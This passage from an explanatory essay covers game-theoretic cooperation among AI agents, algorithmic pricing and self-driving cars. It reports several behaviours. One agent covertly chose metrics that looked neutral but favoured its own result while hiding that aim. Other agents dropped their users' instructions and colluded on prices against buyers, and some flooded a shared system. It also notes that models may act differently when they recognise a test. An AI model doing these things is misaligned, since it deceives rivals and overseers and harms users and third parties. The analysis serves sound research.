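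Anthropic did not assign payoffs to the outcomes, so what an agent gave up by accepting a truce depends on what it could have had otherwise. If only a finished rewrite counts, an agent stuck in an endless conflict gets nothing and so loses nothing by withdrawing, like a driver in Chicken who swerves when the other driver is certain to go straight. An agent that could have won by force does give something up by standing down, but three equally capable copies can each expect to win at most one fight in three.

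Some Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict by agreeing to compare the performance of the three rewritten programs and keep the best. If the test is neutral, each agent has the same one-in-three chance of winning as it would in a fight, without the damage. In one run, however, the agent writing in Rust expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". If such a test gave Rust an 80 per cent chance and each of the others 10 per cent, a selfish rival would do better to fight, unless the damage from fighting exceeded about 23 per cent of the value of winning.

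The other two accepted the contest, lost, and handed over the codebase. Nothing forced them to keep the agreement, so if further resistance had any chance of success, this was strictly a concession. They also abandoned their users' instructions. An agent that concedes at work gives up something that belongs to the person it works for, perhaps without that person's agreement. In many of the truces, the agents asked for a human to intervene, which leaves the decision with the people whose instructions conflict.

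Restraint broke down completely in another of Anthropic's experiments, where agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with up to 30 requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. The situation resembles the public goods game because an agent that waits its turn frees capacity for everyone, with no guarantee of getting any of it back.

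Anthropic mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication in which the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested treated similarity as a reason to cooperate, but these agents evidently did not.

Agents have also sacrificed their own runs to benefit other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, documented this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The proposed explanations, such as a general inclination to help peers, come from reading transcripts and remain untested.

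### Sellers that refuse to undercut

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. In this setup, which economists call Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so in a single round every seller has a reason to undercut the rest until the price is close to cost.

Suppose four sellers with unit costs of 10 each charge 14 and split 100 sales equally, so each earns 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 takes all 100 sales and earns 399. Staying at 14 is therefore a concession, because the seller gives up 299 and leaves the other three with 300 between them. If undercutting sets off a permanent price war in which nobody earns anything, restraint is worthwhile when 100/(1 − δ) is at least 399, where δ is the seller's discount factor. This requires a δ of at least about 3/4. For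 *n* sellers, the threshold is approximately 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

When Anthropic's agents could send private messages, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. This matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreement on minimum prices, because competing sellers also end up charging the same price, just above cost. The level of the matched price would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it.

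The payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma includes everyone affected, but a table for the four sellers would leave out the buyers. At a price of 14, the buyers pay 400 more for their 100 units than they would at cost, and the sellers gain that 400. If the higher price also makes some buyers go without, the buyers lose more than the sellers gain. The strategies that sustain cooperation in tournaments also sustain high prices, and a benchmark that scores only the players would count both as successes.

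### Petrol stations and rented flats

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and a public database records the stations' prices, so rivals can see a price cut at once. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how stations' margins (the price of fuel minus its cost) changed.

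The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the procedure in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

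Stations that adopted the software may have differed from others in ways that also affected their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may subsidise adoption. With this correction, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent in their estimates. They found no increase at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software affected competition and did not merely help stations judge demand.

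In markets with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Reciprocity would produce this pattern, because a station that holds its price while a rival keeps undercutting it loses customers. After every station in a market had adopted, a station was also more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise.

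A seller that undercuts its rivals profits only until they respond, so it gains almost nothing if they take minutes rather than a day. In the terms used earlier, faster responses shorten each round and bring δ closer to 1. None of this is direct proof of collusion, and Clark and Ershov state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software companies or fuel brands. It is also unclear whether neighbouring stations used the same software.

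Oliveira Neto (2026) reports in *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* that a brochure for Aprix, a pricing tool for petrol stations in Brazil, explained the prisoner's dilemma to prospective clients and warned them that a price war could leave every station worse off. Aprix recommended a daily price, which the station's manager had to approve.

Economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, compared Aprix clients with other stations in the same municipalities. The clients' petrol prices rose by an extra 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, but the economists warned that this did not establish causation. CADE settled the case in April 2026 without a final ruling. The Brazilian figure is closer to the German one than it looks, because it measures the change in prices, while the German figure measures the change in margins. If a station's margin were a tenth of the pump price, a 15 per cent rise in the margin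 would add 1.5 per cent to the price. The Brazilian comparison would also understate the rise if the other stations, which compete with Aprix clients, raised their prices in response.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a newer study of a larger market, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected records of which American apartment managers used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. The software may have helped managers respond to the market, or it may have recommended rents that maximised the joint profit of all its users.

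The two are hard to tell apart in a boom, because both lead to higher rents and more empty flats, but they differ in a recession. Between 2008 and 2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings and filled more of their flats, so responsiveness was clearly part of the explanation. But where more of the neighbourhood used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies, which responsiveness alone would not produce.

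Calder-Wang and Kim then modelled renters' choices to test which kind of pricing fitted the data better. Joint profit maximisation fitted better among users of the same software, but not between users of rival products. They estimated the extra charge at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million flats, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. Slides they presented six days after the paper's date give $53 a month, which would be about $2.7 billion a year, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

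Restraint in the rental market may not depend on reciprocity. Petrol stations that respond to each other's price cuts behave like separate players in a repeated game, while landlords who follow recommendations from one system are more like players who have delegated to the mediator in CoopEval. Software that gives weight to every client's profit would tend to recommend higher rents even if no landlord ever punished another for cutting rents.

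However, pricing software does not always keep prices high. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use an algorithm that colluded when it played against copies of itself. Prices started higher when participants could delegate to the algorithm, but fell in later games as people overrode it or undercut it. A seller can easily exploit an algorithm that holds its price by charging less than it does.

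### Agents that trade for people

Buyers can have agents as well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Each person had $100 to spend and told an interviewing model what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what negotiating style. The agents then negotiated without checking back with them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

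Anthropic ran the market four times in all, and only one run counted. In two of the runs, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so, as in the simulated bargaining described earlier, better prices did not come with fewer agreements.

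Aggressive instructions made no clear difference. Items from sellers who had asked for hard bargaining sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the remaining effect was not statistically significant, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. A user's refusal to accept a low price may therefore matter more than a tough manner. This finding is less certain than the one about models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random while participants chose their own instructions. People who wanted a hard bargainer may have owned different things or known less about their value.

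Participants represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. The evolutionary tests in earlier sections assume that agents that earn more become more common. If users cannot tell that their agent concedes too much, they have little reason to replace it, so it could survive longer than those tests predict.

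### Cars that always give way

Self-driving cars regularly make concessions to strangers. Robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo used to always let the other driver go first at American four-way stops, where drivers who arrive together often have to work out the order themselves. The reporter Katherine Bindley gave this example in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

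Human drivers may have learned to take advantage of self-driving cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings of real traffic to compare 706 cases where a human driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 where one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cases at similar speeds.

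Drivers may have been exploiting a car that they expected to brake, or they may have judged correctly that cutting in front of it was safer. They may also simply have had different opportunities to cut in, because Waymo's cars leave more space ahead of them. The cars that cut in front of a Waymo were typically travelling faster than it was, by a wider margin than in cut-ins in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign of exploitation, but a car that is pulling away also needs less room. Very close cut-ins, under five metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9 per cent against 14).

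Waymo has since made its cars less deferential. In Bindley (2025), *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Chris Ludwick, a senior manager, said the company aimed to make them "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Yielding can thus also harm third parties, in this case the drivers stuck behind.

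A fleet of self-driving cars also has a particular reason to care about its reputation. Its cars look alike and run similar software, so a driver who gets past one Waymo learns what to expect from the next. The cars can seldom recognise and reward a driver who once let them in, so indirect reciprocity works mostly against the agent that yields.

The results of the change are hard to assess. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymos had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only the kinds of crashes that people usually report to the police. It did not compare assertive Waymos with deferential ones. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that California regulators banned the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a moving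 police roadblock. Hogan does not link the ban to the assertive settings.

Measuring what a car gains by insisting would require running otherwise identical cars on the same streets, some set to insist and others to yield. Without a control group, an observer can see that an agent gave way, but not what would have happened if it had refused, including whether the other side would have yielded, or whether later good treatment was a response to the concession. Striking incidents are also more likely to be reported than uneventful ones, so a collection of reported incidents cannot show how often agents behave this way.

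### What payoff tables can predict

Stylised games have payoffs and control groups, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to reveal how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple to generalise from, and more complicated versions make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Language models react to changes in wording that don't affect the payoffs, and their training data probably includes the famous games. A model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing a goal, which would give false reassurance about a more capable successor. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

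The objection about incompetence is weaker than it used to be, because the models in CoopEval pursued their own points competently when told to, and Anthropic's sellers needed only three rounds to agree on minimum prices. GPT-5.2 treated people and other agents differently, which suggests that sensitivity to context remains a serious problem. The concern that models recognise tests also applies to Anthropic's shared codebase, since a realistic task can still look like an evaluation.

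The foundation proposes studying specific properties of agents instead. Researchers would measure, for example, whether an agent keeps commitments that have become disadvantageous, how easily others can exploit it, or how much weight it gives to later rewards. They would test each property across many tasks and separately study how it affects outcomes when agents interact.

That second step still needs interactions whose outcomes researchers can interpret, and simple games provide them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a researcher knows how much a player gave up with each concession and can change one feature, such as the chance of another round, while holding the rest constant. Researchers could not do this with the German petrol market. The foundation partly agrees. It endorses simulations that check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted, but rejects them as a direct measure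 of how cooperative an agent is.

The petrol study is an example of the more productive use. The theory of repeated games implies that restraint should be profitable only where rivals reciprocate, and that rivals should respond quickly to price cuts, though it does not give the size of the rise in margins. Assad and colleagues could look for both patterns in data collected for other purposes. A cooperation rate from a payoff table would not have helped them, because it does not show which stations had adopted the software or how fast their neighbours would respond.
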